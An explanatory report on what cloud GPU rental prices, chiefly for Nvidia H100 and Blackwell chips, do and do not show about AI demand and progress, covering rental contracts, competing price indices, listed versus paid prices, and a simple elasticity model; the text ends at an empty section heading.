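# What Cloud GPU Rental Prices Reveal, and Fail to Reveal, About AI Progress

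## What is rented, by whom, and why the price is read as a sign of AI progress

Cloud GPU rental is the sale of computing time on GPUs, the specialised chips that run artificial intelligence. Customers use chips in data centres over the internet and pay an hourly rate in dollars for each one. Data firms publish average prices, some of them daily, and investors, journalists and chipmakers cite these averages as evidence about AI progress.

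Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, began shipping the H100 in 2022. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper to rent as it ages, but in November 2026 an H100 cost an average of about $3.11 an hour, nearly 60% more than a year before. The figure comes from an index compiled by the data firm Silicon Data, as reported in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026).

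Investors trade on GPU rental prices. On 17 September 2026, a note to customers from one GPU rental company lifted the shares of two others, Nebius by 10% and IREN by 6%, according to *IREN Climbs 6%, Nebius Jumps 10% as GPU Rental Rates Head Higher* (Moadel, 2026). CoreWeave, a rival with the same business model, fell on the same news.

### The chips and the GPU-hour

An accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most accelerators for rent are Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first designed to draw video-game images.

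An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights, and training sets them. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text and compares its guess at the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that came next. It then works out which way a small change to each weight would have improved the guess, makes the changes, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers. The cells of the result don't depend on each other, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at once, far more than an ordinary processor can. A big training run still takes thousands of GPUs for weeks, and they sit in one building on a very fast network because they have to exchange results constantly.

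Inference means running a finished model. The chip has to go through the model's fixed weights again for every token of an answer, so a long answer costs more than a short one, and the load rises and falls with the number of users. Training and inference can favour different chips. Inference on the largest models runs best on Nvidia's newest racks, which link 72 GPUs into something like a single machine, while H100s are still the best value for some training, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, a report by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm that also helps AI companies find GPUs to rent. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, lists the H100's usual jobs as live inference, training small and medium-sized models, and fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular task.

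GPU rentals are measured in GPU-hours, each being the use of one GPU for one hour. One GPU for a day and 24 GPUs for an hour are both 24 GPU-hours. At $3.11 per GPU-hour, running two H100s around the clock costs about $4,540 a month, which 星島日報 compared with September's median Manhattan apartment rent of $4,900. Few customers run GPUs nonstop. Akash Network, a marketplace for computing power, gives the example of a renter who switches a GPU off overnight. Running it 16 hours a day uses 480 GPU-hours a month instead of 720, which cuts the bill by a third.

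A GPU-hour is not a fixed amount of computing, though, because the GPUs differ. Nvidia brings out a new generation every two years or so and names each after a scientist. Ampere, from 2020, includes the A100. Hopper includes the H100 and its successor the H200. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300, and also the GB200 and GB300, which pair the same GPUs with a general-purpose processor of Nvidia's own. Rubin comes next. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that 75 providers post for 17 GPU models, none of them yet a Rubin chip. The median prices for rental by the hour in November 2026 climb steeply with each generation:

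| Chip | Generation | Median posted price per GPU-hour | Multiple of the A100 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | $1.94 | 1.0 |
| H100 | Hopper | $3.92 | 2.0 |
| H200 | Hopper | $4.61 | 2.4 |
| B200 | Blackwell | $7.99 | 4.1 |
| B300 | Blackwell | $9.32 | 4.8 |

(The H100 costs $3.92 here and $3.11 on Silicon Data's index in the same month, because the two compilers count different things.)

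What a renter cares about is the cost of finishing a job, which is the hourly price multiplied by the hours the job takes. Akash Network's own H100s cost about 83% more per hour than its A100s, so the H100 is the cheaper choice only if it finishes the job at least 1.83 times as fast. For inference the same sum gives a cost per token:

cost per token = rental price per GPU-hour ÷ tokens produced per GPU-hour

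The number of tokens a GPU can produce per hour has grown very quickly. In another report, SemiAnalysis put the output of Blackwell chips on the most demanding models at thirty times that of Hopper chips a year earlier, though the gain probably reflects a year of better software as well as better chips. If that figure is roughly right, a Blackwell B200 rented at twice the hourly price of a Hopper H100 produces tokens at about a fifteenth of the cost.

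Nvidia's rival AMD makes the MI300X, which has a median price of $2.92 in Sarı's index, and Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. But when a newspaper reports "the price of a GPU", it nearly always means one of the Nvidia chips in the table, most often the H100.

### Who sells, and on what terms

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They sell GPU time alongside storage, databases and other computing services. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, mainly rent out GPUs. Marketplaces own few or no GPUs and match people who have spare ones with people who want to rent them.

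The same chip can cost very different amounts depending on the seller. On 5 November 2026 Sarı found H200s at $2.09 an hour from a small provider called Beam and at $13.78 from Microsoft. Part of the gap reflects different configurations, but hyperscalers generally charge more. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, puts neocloud prices 40% to 70% below the hyperscalers' for identical hardware. TrendForce, a market-research firm, relayed a 2025 *Financial Times* finding that hyperscalers had left their rates largely unchanged while smaller competitors cut theirs, which lowered the average.

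The categories overlap. A hyperscaler will sometimes rent a whole cluster from a neocloud and rent it on to an AI lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains its own large models. Renters also sublet. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces when almost nothing else was available. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* recounts brokers' descriptions of start-ups quietly looking for subtenants because they had committed to more than they needed. Subletting can therefore happen in a shortage or a glut, so a single report of it doesn't show which one the market is in.

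The simplest rental arrangement is on-demand, where the provider posts an hourly price and the customer rents for as long as they like. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*, a seller's own page, advertises a one-hour minimum and a set-up time of about 90 seconds, and pitches the service at "solo builders". Small teams use it too, as does anyone who needs to run an experiment the same day. Providers seldom change on-demand prices, and do so only when utilisation, the share of their stock that customers are renting, is very high or very low.

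Spot rental gives customers a discount on spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice. In November 2026, Sarı measured the discount at about 46% for mainstream chips, comparing offers from the same provider for the same GPU model. Spot rental suits jobs that save their progress often and can tolerate interruption. The discount depends on spare capacity, and during the early-2026 shortage customers were competing to pay Amazon $14 an hour for spot B200s. Some price indices use "spot" for any short-term rental, whether or not the provider can take it back.

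With a reserved contract, the customer rents a number of GPUs for a fixed term, from about three months to three years, at a privately negotiated price. Start-ups with an AI product and smaller labs do most of their renting this way. Reserved rates are usually lower than on-demand rates. IntuitionLabs puts the discount for multi-year deals at 25% to 50%. In Sarı's data, the median B300 price is $5.02 reserved and $9.32 on demand, but the two medians come from different sets of providers, so the actual discount could be larger or smaller. SemiAnalysis regards one-year contracts as the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market, because they reflect demand from both ordinary companies and the overflow from the largest buyers.

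A long-term offtake is a four- or five-year contract for an entire cluster, often 50 or 100 megawatts, which is roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest Blackwell GPUs. AI labs are the main customers, and they get a say in the cluster's design and certainty that they will have the capacity. The contract also helps the neocloud borrow, since a creditworthy tenant's promise to pay for five years supports a five-year loan. If the tenant is a young lab, a hyperscaler may sign the contract instead so that the loan is backed by its credit rating.

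Once a lab has signed a contract for chips, they are captive compute, meaning nobody offers them on the open market and outsiders cannot see an hourly price for them. Accelerators that a hyperscaler buys for its own products are also captive. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that most of the large clusters then coming into service were captive to AI labs, and that most GPU rental by value took place under contract. The posted hourly price that people chart and quote therefore covers a rather small part of the market, whose customers are mostly not the ones training the best models.

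### Capability, demand and expectations

People read the rental price as a sign of three things: how capable AI models are now, how much people want to use them, and what buyers expect in the future. These are easy to confuse because they tend to rise together in a boom.

Of the kinds of AI progress that people read into GPU rental prices, model capability has the least direct link to them. A better model can raise rents only through demand, by making more tasks worth giving to a machine. Better methods can also reduce demand by getting the same answer in fewer GPU-hours. Some observers still link rents to model launches. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz tracked the gap between the hourly prices of the B200 and the older H200, which had shrunk to $0.28 by November 2025. After OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the gap widened to $1.80, which Tunguz takes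 as a sign that new models need new chips. He may be right, but labs now launch models so often that almost any price rise will follow a launch. The cost of computer memory also jumped in the same months, which made servers more expensive and led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters.

The most common inference attributes rising prices for old chips to demand, and concludes that AI must be getting more useful. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a version of this argument at a conference. According to *Jensen Huang*, an account of the talk on the technology site KOCPC, he said that a hundred times as many people now wanted to use AI, and that GPUs from four or five years ago were therefore "rising in price faster than good wine". Huang sells GPUs, so he benefits if customers believe they hold their value. The inference is weak whoever makes it, because prices can also rise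 when supply falls or, in this market, when financing changes. 星島日報 reports a suggestion from the financial site ZeroHedge that part of the 2026 rise was a disguised credit squeeze, in which lenders would advance less money against chips, so companies that had meant to buy GPUs rented them instead. If so, that part of the rise did not come from people using more AI.

People also make this inference in reverse, from falling prices, and it has the same gap. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* presents a sudden surplus of servers as a test of the belief that demand for Nvidia's chips is insatiable. A surplus could mean that customers have lost interest, or that too many servers arrived in the same month.

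Investors also gauge demand by the price that AI companies charge per token. In 2026, token prices and GPU rents moved in opposite directions, as Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. The formula for cost per token shows how both can happen at once. When each GPU-hour yields many more tokens, an AI company can pay more for the hour and charge less per token.

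Expectations are easiest to see in long contracts. CoreWeave has signed customers for A100s into 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Those customers presumably expect computing power to stay scarce, since otherwise they could wait and rent something better for less. A one-hour rental requires no such expectation, because the renter can leave at the end of the hour. Some analysts nonetheless treat short-term rents as a forecast. In July 2026 Jing Sima, a strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, put GPU rents among four warning signs of an AI bubble, in remarks that 高 (2026) reported in *AI周期走到“加时赛”，值得关注的四个资本开支泡沫预警信号*. Sima's view was that older chips give the earliest warning, because when their rents weaken, large customers are probably waiting for the next generation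 and small ones have begun to cut their budgets. Sima saw a slight warning already, as rents on older chips had slipped. By early September, however, the H100's rent had risen 22% in a month on the trading platform Ornn, contrary to what the July warning suggested.

Share prices are a purer measure of expectations than rental prices, because shareholders are buying profits that mostly lie years ahead. By late November 2026, Nvidia's shares had fallen by almost half from their October peak, while its four-year-old chip still rented for far more than a year earlier.

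## How GPU rental prices are measured

Cloud companies don't publish what their customers actually pay, so nobody knows the average price of a GPU-hour. Data firms estimate it from the prices they can collect. Some use advertised prices, others use the prices of completed deals, and each firm averages them in its own way. As a result, an H100 cost $3.11 an hour on one measure and $3.92 on another in November 2026.

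### Silicon Data's daily index

Silicon Data publishes an H100 price every US business day, and financial terminals carry it under the ticker SDH100RT. Carmen Li, who previously worked on data at Bloomberg, founded the company because small AI firms couldn't predict what GPU time would cost them, according to *A Price Index Could Clarify Opaque GPU Rental Costs for AI*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. At launch, the company processed 3.5 million data points a day from more than 30 sources.

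The data are mostly rental listings from cloud companies, brokers and marketplaces. Silicon Data filters out extreme prices and combines the rest into one figure. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to the index, describes the method as "not a simple average" but gives no formula. Silicon Data calls the result a spot price, in the commodity trader's sense of a price for immediate use.

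The company has separate indexes for neoclouds and hyperscalers. In mid-2026 an H100 cost about $2.60 on the neocloud index and $7.40 on the hyperscaler index. SDH100RT is the neocloud index, so it excludes Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Several parties have money at stake in Silicon Data's index. The large trading firms DRW and Jump back the company, and CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes futures that settle on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 prices. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month of one GPU, so a one-cent error in the index would move $7.30 per contract from one trader to another. In theCUBE's video interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li also represents Compute Exchange, which sells refurbished GPUs. Sellers of used GPUs do better when rents are high. But traders would abandon an index that was visibly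 biased upwards, so Silicon Data has a good reason to be accurate.

### Ornn's index of completed deals

The start-up Ornn says its index includes only completed transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). The advantage is that somebody paid each price, whereas an index of listings may include a GPU that was advertised at $5 an hour for months and never rented. The drawback is that the deals differ from day to day. If one large customer negotiates a big discount on a quiet day, the average falls even though no seller has cut its prices.

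Ornn earns money from trade in the market whose prices it measures. Its co-founder Wayne Nelms told theCUBE that it runs an exchange matching people who have GPUs with people who want them. It also offers futures and puts (contracts that pay out when a price falls) on its own index, according to *Backing Ornn*, an account by Galaxy, one of its investors.

In late May 2026, Ornn's H100 price rose to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gradually to $2.64. News reports of falling GPU rents used Ornn's figures. The unofficial guide to Silicon Data's index suggests that Ornn's swings came from a narrower sample, which may be right. But advertised prices change slowly, so Silicon Data's index may have missed a brief, real surge in demand for GPUs. The choice of index matters a great deal for explaining that week, but little for comparing May with the previous winter, because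 the two ended a cent apart.

### SemiAnalysis's survey and composite

SemiAnalysis publishes two H100 prices. The first comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 neoclouds and other buyers and sellers of computing, and covers only one-year contracts. SemiAnalysis reports the middle half of prices, from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For March 2026 that range was $2.00 to $2.70, and the headline figure was its midpoint, $2.35.

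The survey's strength is that every price is for the same chip over the same term. In the survey, prices rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. The October range ($1.45 to $1.95) lies entirely below the March one, so the rise doesn't depend on using midpoints. The survey's weakness is that people report their own prices, and a neocloud might want the market to believe that rents are high. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against transaction data and deals that it arranges itself, but it also sells the detailed figures and, as a broker, takes part in the market it surveys. The prices also assume that the customer pays 25% in advance, so they aren't quite comparable with rates for customers who pay by the hour.

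The second price is an hourly composite, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, and reduces each provider to a single price per hour. It then averages these prices, giving hyperscalers more weight than the others. For the H100, it also blends in its survey results, phasing in each new one gradually so that the index doesn't jump. When a provider's price is missing for an hour, SemiAnalysis uses the last available price for a limited time.

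The two series can diverge sharply. Between October 2025 and March 2026, in the middle of a shortage, the one-year price rose by almost 40% while the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80. The most likely reason is the composite's heavy weight on hyperscalers, whose prices rarely move.

### Medians of posted prices

The simplest approach is to take the median of the prices listed on providers' websites. Sarı first takes the median of each provider's weekly prices over a month, then the median across providers. A single extremely high price distorts a median less than it distorts an average. But the median can change even when no provider changes its prices, because providers may be added to or dropped from the list.

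Suppose seven providers advertise H100s at $1.90, $2.20, $2.50, $2.90, $3.60, $6.00 and $7.40. The median is $2.90. Customers then rent everything the two cheapest providers have, and those two take down their listings. The median of the remaining five is $3.60, a rise of 24%, though nobody has raised a price. Here the higher median reflects real demand, but it would have risen by the same amount if the two cheapest providers had gone bankrupt or the data firm had stopped tracking them.

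The mix of chips can have an even larger effect. Sarı's index has a category for the newest chips, with a median of $5.45 in November 2026. Its four chips have medians of $0.72 (the RTX 5090, a gaming card), $2.92 (AMD's MI300X), $7.99 (the B200) and $9.32 (the B300). The $5.45 is the midpoint between the MI300X and the B200, not the price of any chip. Without the B300, which began shipping only in late 2025, the median would be $2.92, so adding one expensive chip can nearly double the category's price. Sarı reports that this category rose from $2.12 in October 2024, and an unknown part of that rise must come from new chips joining the list.

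A single GPU model name can cover different products. Sarı's A100 price mixes cards with 40 and 80 gigabytes of memory, and his other prices mix versions with faster and slower connections between GPUs.

A GPU price index depends on which listings it includes and how it weights them. CF Benchmarks, a company that calculates reference prices for financial products, has drafted an index for H100 rentals. *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) gives the full formula, which averages on-demand listings from 15 named providers and excludes hyperscalers. Every listing has equal weight, but no provider may account for more than 25% of the total. The formula spreads any excess over the other providers in proportion to their listings.

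Suppose one marketplace has 60 listings at $2.00 and four other providers have ten each at $3.00. A plain average of the 100 listings is $2.40. With the cap, the marketplace counts for 25% and the others for 75%, so the index is $2.75. Both figures are defensible measures of the H100 rental price.

### Listed prices and paid prices

The largest gaps are between advertised prices and the prices customers pay. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared a volume-weighted index of completed neocloud H100 rentals with the median of 36 H100 listings from 34 providers. EconoTimes doesn't name the index, but the description fits Ornn's. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* (2026) made a similar comparison for Blackwell chips, using privately negotiated deals from April.

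Hyperscalers advertise much higher prices for on-demand GPUs than for spot capacity. *SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of its training method using public H100 rates of about $10.08 on demand and $2.87 for spot capacity.

| Chip and date | Lower price | Higher price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, October 2026 | $2.74, completed neocloud rentals | $3.53, median listing | 22% |
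| B200, April 2026 | $3.82, private deals | $5.24, neocloud listings | 27% |
| B300, April 2026 | $4.03, private deals | $5.20, neocloud listings | 22% |
| H100 at hyperscalers, June 2026 | $2.87, spot | $10.08, on-demand | 72% |

EconoTimes warns against comparing its two figures directly, because they come from different providers and slightly different dates. Compute Desk sells indices of private deals, so it gains if people distrust listed prices. Still, the discount is between 22% and 27% in two separate sets of data, so a buyer of any size will probably pay about a quarter less than the advertised rate.

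Indices of completed deals don't agree with each other either. Compute Desk's private B200 deals averaged $3.82 in April 2026, while Ornn's B200 index rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April, according to Tunguz. A monthly average trails a price that is rising this fast, but it's unclear how much of the gap comes from timing and how much from the two firms seeing different deals.

Most GPU rental happens under private contracts, whose prices are hard for outsiders to learn. Neither Silicon Data nor Ornn has access to the contracts of the largest players, such as Google and Meta, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*. Don Wilson, the founder of DRW, said that hyperscalers "benefit from opaque pricing", though DRW backs Silicon Data, so he has a financial interest in price transparency. A large cloud company that negotiates each deal separately can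 charge one customer more than another. It can also bundle GPUs with storage and other services, which leaves no clear GPU price to report.

Secrecy may also make the prices of finished deals erratic. Compute Desk found that the newer B300 and the older B200 swapped places as the more expensive chip four times in about two months. It argues that more deals produce more noise because buyers and sellers can't see what anyone else has paid. That is plausible, but B300 trading was only two months old, and when there are few deals, the average can swing because a different sort of customer signed that week.

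### Why posted prices stay flat and then jump

Because providers seldom change their on-demand prices, a change in demand shows up first in how many GPUs customers rent.

A provider with 1,000 GPUs might rent out 600 of them in January, 750 in February and 980 in March, all at $3.00 an hour. In April, with almost none left, it might raise the price to $3.60. A price chart would show no change until April, although demand had been growing since January. For this reason, SemiAnalysis regards utilisation, not price, as the best quick indicator of demand for on-demand GPUs. From February to April 2026, its own record gave no on-demand H100 price, only the note "Sold Out".

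Once every GPU is busy, utilisation can't rise, so it stops being informative too. The remaining signs of demand are waiting lists and customers who can't find a machine, which few data firms count. Utilisation is also hard to see from outside. In November 2026 Sarı could confirm that GPUs were available for only 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. These are percentages of listings, though, and a listing from a provider with one free GPU may look the same as a listing from a provider with 5,000.

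Marketplaces are an exception, because many owners each set their own price and the number of available machines is public. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deadline-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Fine-Tuning with Spot Market Predictions*, recorded the price and availability of A100s on the marketplace Vast.ai every half hour for ten days. More GPUs tended to be available in the daytime than at night. The median price was about 60% of the 90th-percentile price, a wide spread for nominally the same chip.

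The filters that data firms use to catch bad data can make sticky prices worse. CF Benchmarks' draft excludes a provider whose average price changes by more than 33% from its last accepted price, and readmits it only when its price comes within 30% of the median of the remaining providers. This catches typing errors. But if a sold-out provider raises its price from $2.00 to $3.00 while the median is $2.20, its new price is 36% above the median, so the index leaves out the increase until competitors raise their prices too. SemiAnalysis also rejects implausibly large jumps, though an error can be hard to distinguish from a real increase by a provider that waited too long to change its price.

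### Amazon's early spot prices

Even a price that changes constantly may not be a market price. Amazon began renting out spare servers by auction in December 2009. Customers bid the most they would pay, and Amazon published a spot price that changed over time. Anyone who had bid above the spot price got a machine at that price. Amazon didn't disclose how it set the price, and many researchers assumed it was based on the bids and the amount of spare capacity.

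Orna Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues tested the assumption that supply and demand set Amazon's spot prices in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, first published in 2011. In Amazon's published price histories, they found that prices mostly moved at random within a narrow band. They argued that Amazon had a hidden reserve price, a minimum below which it wouldn't sell, and that a computer program kept changing this minimum at random. Their simulation of such a program produced price histories much like the real ones. They concluded that supply and demand usually did not set the price.

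The researchers had only outside evidence, and a simulation that resembles the real data doesn't prove that Amazon used the same method. They also didn't rule out that competition between customers sometimes set the price, particularly when it rose above the band. But if they were right, a random number generator produced most of the movement in Amazon's spot price in 2010, so a change in a published price doesn't necessarily reflect a change in demand.

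In late 2017, Amazon stopped requiring customers to bid for spot machines. They pay the current spot price, which Amazon adjusts gradually according to longer-term trends in supply and demand, and they can still set a maximum. The new prices are steadier and easier to plan around, but they respond more slowly. A sudden shortage now tends to cause interrupted jobs or refused requests for machines before it raises the price. The seller therefore manages the $2.87 spot H100 price in the table, even though "spot" suggests an open market.

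### From dollars per hour to dollars per token

Even an accurate price per GPU-hour would not measure the price of computing, because an hour buys more computation on some chips than on others. Economists handle this with quality adjustment, which means dividing the price by some measure of what the buyer gets. For GPUs, the two obvious measures are the number of arithmetic operations the chip can perform and the number of tokens it produces.

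By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 can perform about 3.56 billion billion operations an hour on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, and a B200 about 8.1 billion billion. The rental prices and token speeds in this example are invented but realistic. A company runs a chatbot on H100s in its first year and improves its software in the second. It then moves to B200s, and in the fourth year it switches to a larger and better model:

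| | Price per GPU-hour | Tokens per second | Price per billion billion operations | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: H100 | $2.00 | 800 | $0.56 | $0.69 |
| Year 2: H100, better software | $3.00 | 1,600 | $0.84 | $0.52 |
| Year 3: B200 | $5.50 | 5,000 | $0.68 | $0.31 |
| Year 4: B200, larger model | $4.50 | 1,250 | $0.56 | $1.00 |

In the first row, a GPU that rents for $2.00 an hour produces 800 tokens a second, or 2.88 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $0.69. In the second year, the prices of a GPU-hour and an operation both rise by half, but tokens get 25% cheaper because software doubles the number of tokens each GPU produces. In the third year, the hourly price rises another 83%, while operations and tokens both get cheaper. In the fourth year, GPU-hours and operations get cheaper, but the price of a million tokens more than triples because the larger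 model needs far more computation for each one.

Someone who saw only the hourly price would think that computing got steadily more expensive until year four and then got cheaper, but the chatbot company's price per million tokens fell until year four and then rose. Even the price per million tokens doesn't account for quality, because the tokens in year four come from a better model and may be worth the extra money.

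No single conversion is right for every customer. In *Agora*, McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026) ran eight language models in various ways on the same server of eight B200s and measured how heavily each job used the arithmetic units, the memory and the links between GPUs. Some of these measures differed by up to 45 times between jobs, although a customer would pay the same hourly rate for all of them. When a model writes a long answer, for example, the memory can run at full speed while the arithmetic units are nearly idle. A new chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory speed would do little to speed up that job, but it might halve the time a model takes to read long documents.

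## What sets the price of a GPU-hour

The number of GPUs for rent barely changes from week to week, because building a data centre takes most of a year and building a chip factory takes two or three. In the short run, then, the price depends on demand for the chips that already exist.

Owners also cannot store an unused GPU-hour and sell it later, as Zhu points out in *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026). An owner with idle chips will therefore take almost any price above the cost of running them, while an owner with a waiting list can charge much more.

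### The last customer served

In this made-up market, four customers want to rent from a stock of 100 identical GPUs:

| Customer | GPUs wanted | Most it would pay per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | $12.00 |
| Chatbot company | 50 | $5.00 |
| Start-up | 40 | $2.50 |
| University lab | 30 | $0.90 |

The bank and the chatbot company take 70 GPUs between them, and the start-up gets the other 30. The price settles at $2.50 for everyone, including the bank. If owners asked for more, the start-up would leave and 30 GPUs would sit idle. If they asked for less, the start-up would want all 40 and bid the price back up.

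If supply grows by 20 GPUs, or 20%, the start-up gets all it wants, the university lab gets ten, and the price falls 64% to $0.90.

If there are again 100 GPUs and the bank's AI model improves so much that each GPU-hour is worth $100 to the bank, the price stays at $2.50 and the bank keeps the difference. The price changes only if the bank now wants more GPUs. If it wants 60 instead of 20, it and the chatbot company use all 100, the start-up drops out, and the price doubles to $5.00. The value of the work limits what a buyer will pay, but the market price can be far below that limit.

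The lowest price owners will accept is the cost of power and upkeep. If the example had 150 GPUs, ten would be idle even at $0.90, and owners would undercut each other until renting out a GPU was hardly better than switching it off. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how AI companies bill their customers, assumes an eight-GPU server that costs $285,000 and draws 10.2 kilowatts, with electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. That gives a rough estimate of 19 cents of electricity per GPU-hour, plus 17 cents of upkeep. Space in a data centre costs another 29 cents, which the owner can avoid only if the lease allows it.

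Buying the equipment costs about $1.24 per GPU-hour over five years with interest, far more than running it. If customers rent the GPU 70% of the time, the owner has to earn about $2.40 per rented hour, plus electricity, to break even. At 50%, it is $3.40. Once the owner has bought the chip, that money is gone whether or not anyone rents it, so an owner losing money at $1.00 an hour is still better off renting it out than leaving it idle. But a price that low discourages people from buying more chips, which is how a glut eventually ends.

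Prices can also stay well above cost. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) put the hourly cost of an A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, at about $0.79, counting depreciation, power and maintenance. Major clouds were charging $2.82 to $5.64 for comparable computing.

Companies that own their chips face the same price indirectly. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) uses the H100's rental price, which it takes to be $2.40 an hour, as the value of the last GPU-hour a company uses internally. If that hour were worth less to the company, it would do better to rent the chip to someone else. This reasoning fits a hyperscaler that already sells to outsiders well, but it fits an AI lab less well because a lab may refuse to sell computing to its rivals at any ordinary price.

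### A small model

Most customers don't want GPU-hours for their own sake. They want tokens, so a model of rental prices has to start with the demand for tokens. It needs four quantities besides the rental price, r:

- A is the number of tokens a GPU produces per hour.
- N is the number of GPUs available.
- B is the strength of demand for tokens, meaning how many people would buy at a given price.
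- e is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which token use rises when the token price falls by 1%.

Customers buy B × p^(−e) tokens an hour when the price of a token is p. The GPUs together produce N × A tokens an hour. If many companies rent GPUs and sell tokens in competition with each other, they push the price of a token down to what it costs them, which is r/A. Setting the tokens produced equal to the tokens bought gives

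N × A = B × (r/A)^(−e)

and solving for the rental price gives

**r = (B/N)^(1/e) × A^((e−1)/e)**

Demand and the number of chips affect the rental price only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the price unchanged. A's exponent is positive if e is above 1, negative if e is below 1, and zero if e is 1.

When efficiency, A, doubles, each GPU-hour yields twice as many tokens to sell, but the extra tokens push down the price of each one. If the elasticity of demand, e, is 2, the price of a token falls by 29%, so an hour's output sells for 41% more than before. If e is 0.5, customers have little use for extra tokens, so the price falls by 75% and an hour's output sells for half as much.

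In this scheme, better models raise B and new data centres raise N. More efficient software raises A, sometimes by a lot. In *AI Value Capture*, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) show that a B300 can produce about 1,000, 8,000 or 14,000 tokens a second on the same model, depending on which software optimisations the operator uses.

A new model can raise both A and B if it is more useful and also cheaper to run. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI credits its GPT-5.6 Sol model with finding ways to run itself more efficiently. A also depends on how quickly the seller promises to respond. A GPU that processes many requests together produces more tokens in total, but each customer waits longer, so Zhu's fast interactive service gets fewer tokens from the same chip than work that can wait.

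Now let A double and N rise by half, with B unchanged. That would be a year of better software and busy construction in which AI became no more useful. A GPU that rented for $3.00 would then rent for:

| Elasticity (e) | Effect of doubling A | Effect of 50% more GPUs | New rental price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.82 | $3.46 | +15% |
| 1.1 | × 1.07 | × 0.69 | $2.21 | −26% |
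| 1 | × 1.00 | × 0.67 | $2.00 | −33% |
| 0.5 | × 0.50 | × 0.44 | $0.67 | −78% |

Every row assumes the same technical advance and the same construction, and the rows differ only in e, which measures how strongly customers' demand responds to the price of tokens. Tokens get cheaper in every row, even the first, where they cost 42% less although the GPU costs 15% more. With these numbers, the rental price rises only if e is above about 1.58.

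### The Jevons question

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because cheap steam power would find many new uses. This report uses "the Jevons question" to mean whether demand for tokens is elastic enough for efficiency to raise demand for GPUs. In the model, the answer depends on whether e is above 1. In the short run, with the number of GPUs fixed, the extra demand would raise the rental price.

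*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that demand for tokens is highly elastic. When tokens get cheaper, it says, software companies run their programs more often and also redesign them to reason for longer, remember more and call more tools, so each task uses many more tokens. Coding agents that work for an hour at a time make this plausible. But the paper's evidence is a mathematical proof and a simulation built on the same assumptions, which show that the mechanism could work but not how strong it is.

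In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated short-run elasticities just above 1 and concluded that the scope for Jevons effects was limited. Their estimates are close to the second row of the table, where efficiency hardly affects the rental price and new data centres lower it.

Discounts on individual models can make total demand for tokens look much more elastic than it is. OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* by OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. If the discount was about 80%, the size of the Luna price cut in Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), that implies an elasticity of about 1.6. But most of the share that the discounted models gained came from other labs. Customers who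 switch free up GPUs at the lab they leave, and GPU rents depend on total demand for tokens.

Demand is probably more elastic in the long run. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a lower price eventually brings in work that wasn't worth doing before, so each token can get cheaper while the system as a whole stays congested. People first bought electricity for lighting, and most of its later uses took years to appear. If AI follows a similar pattern, the same efficiency gain could lower rental prices for the first few months and raise them a few years later.

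### One price, three unknowns

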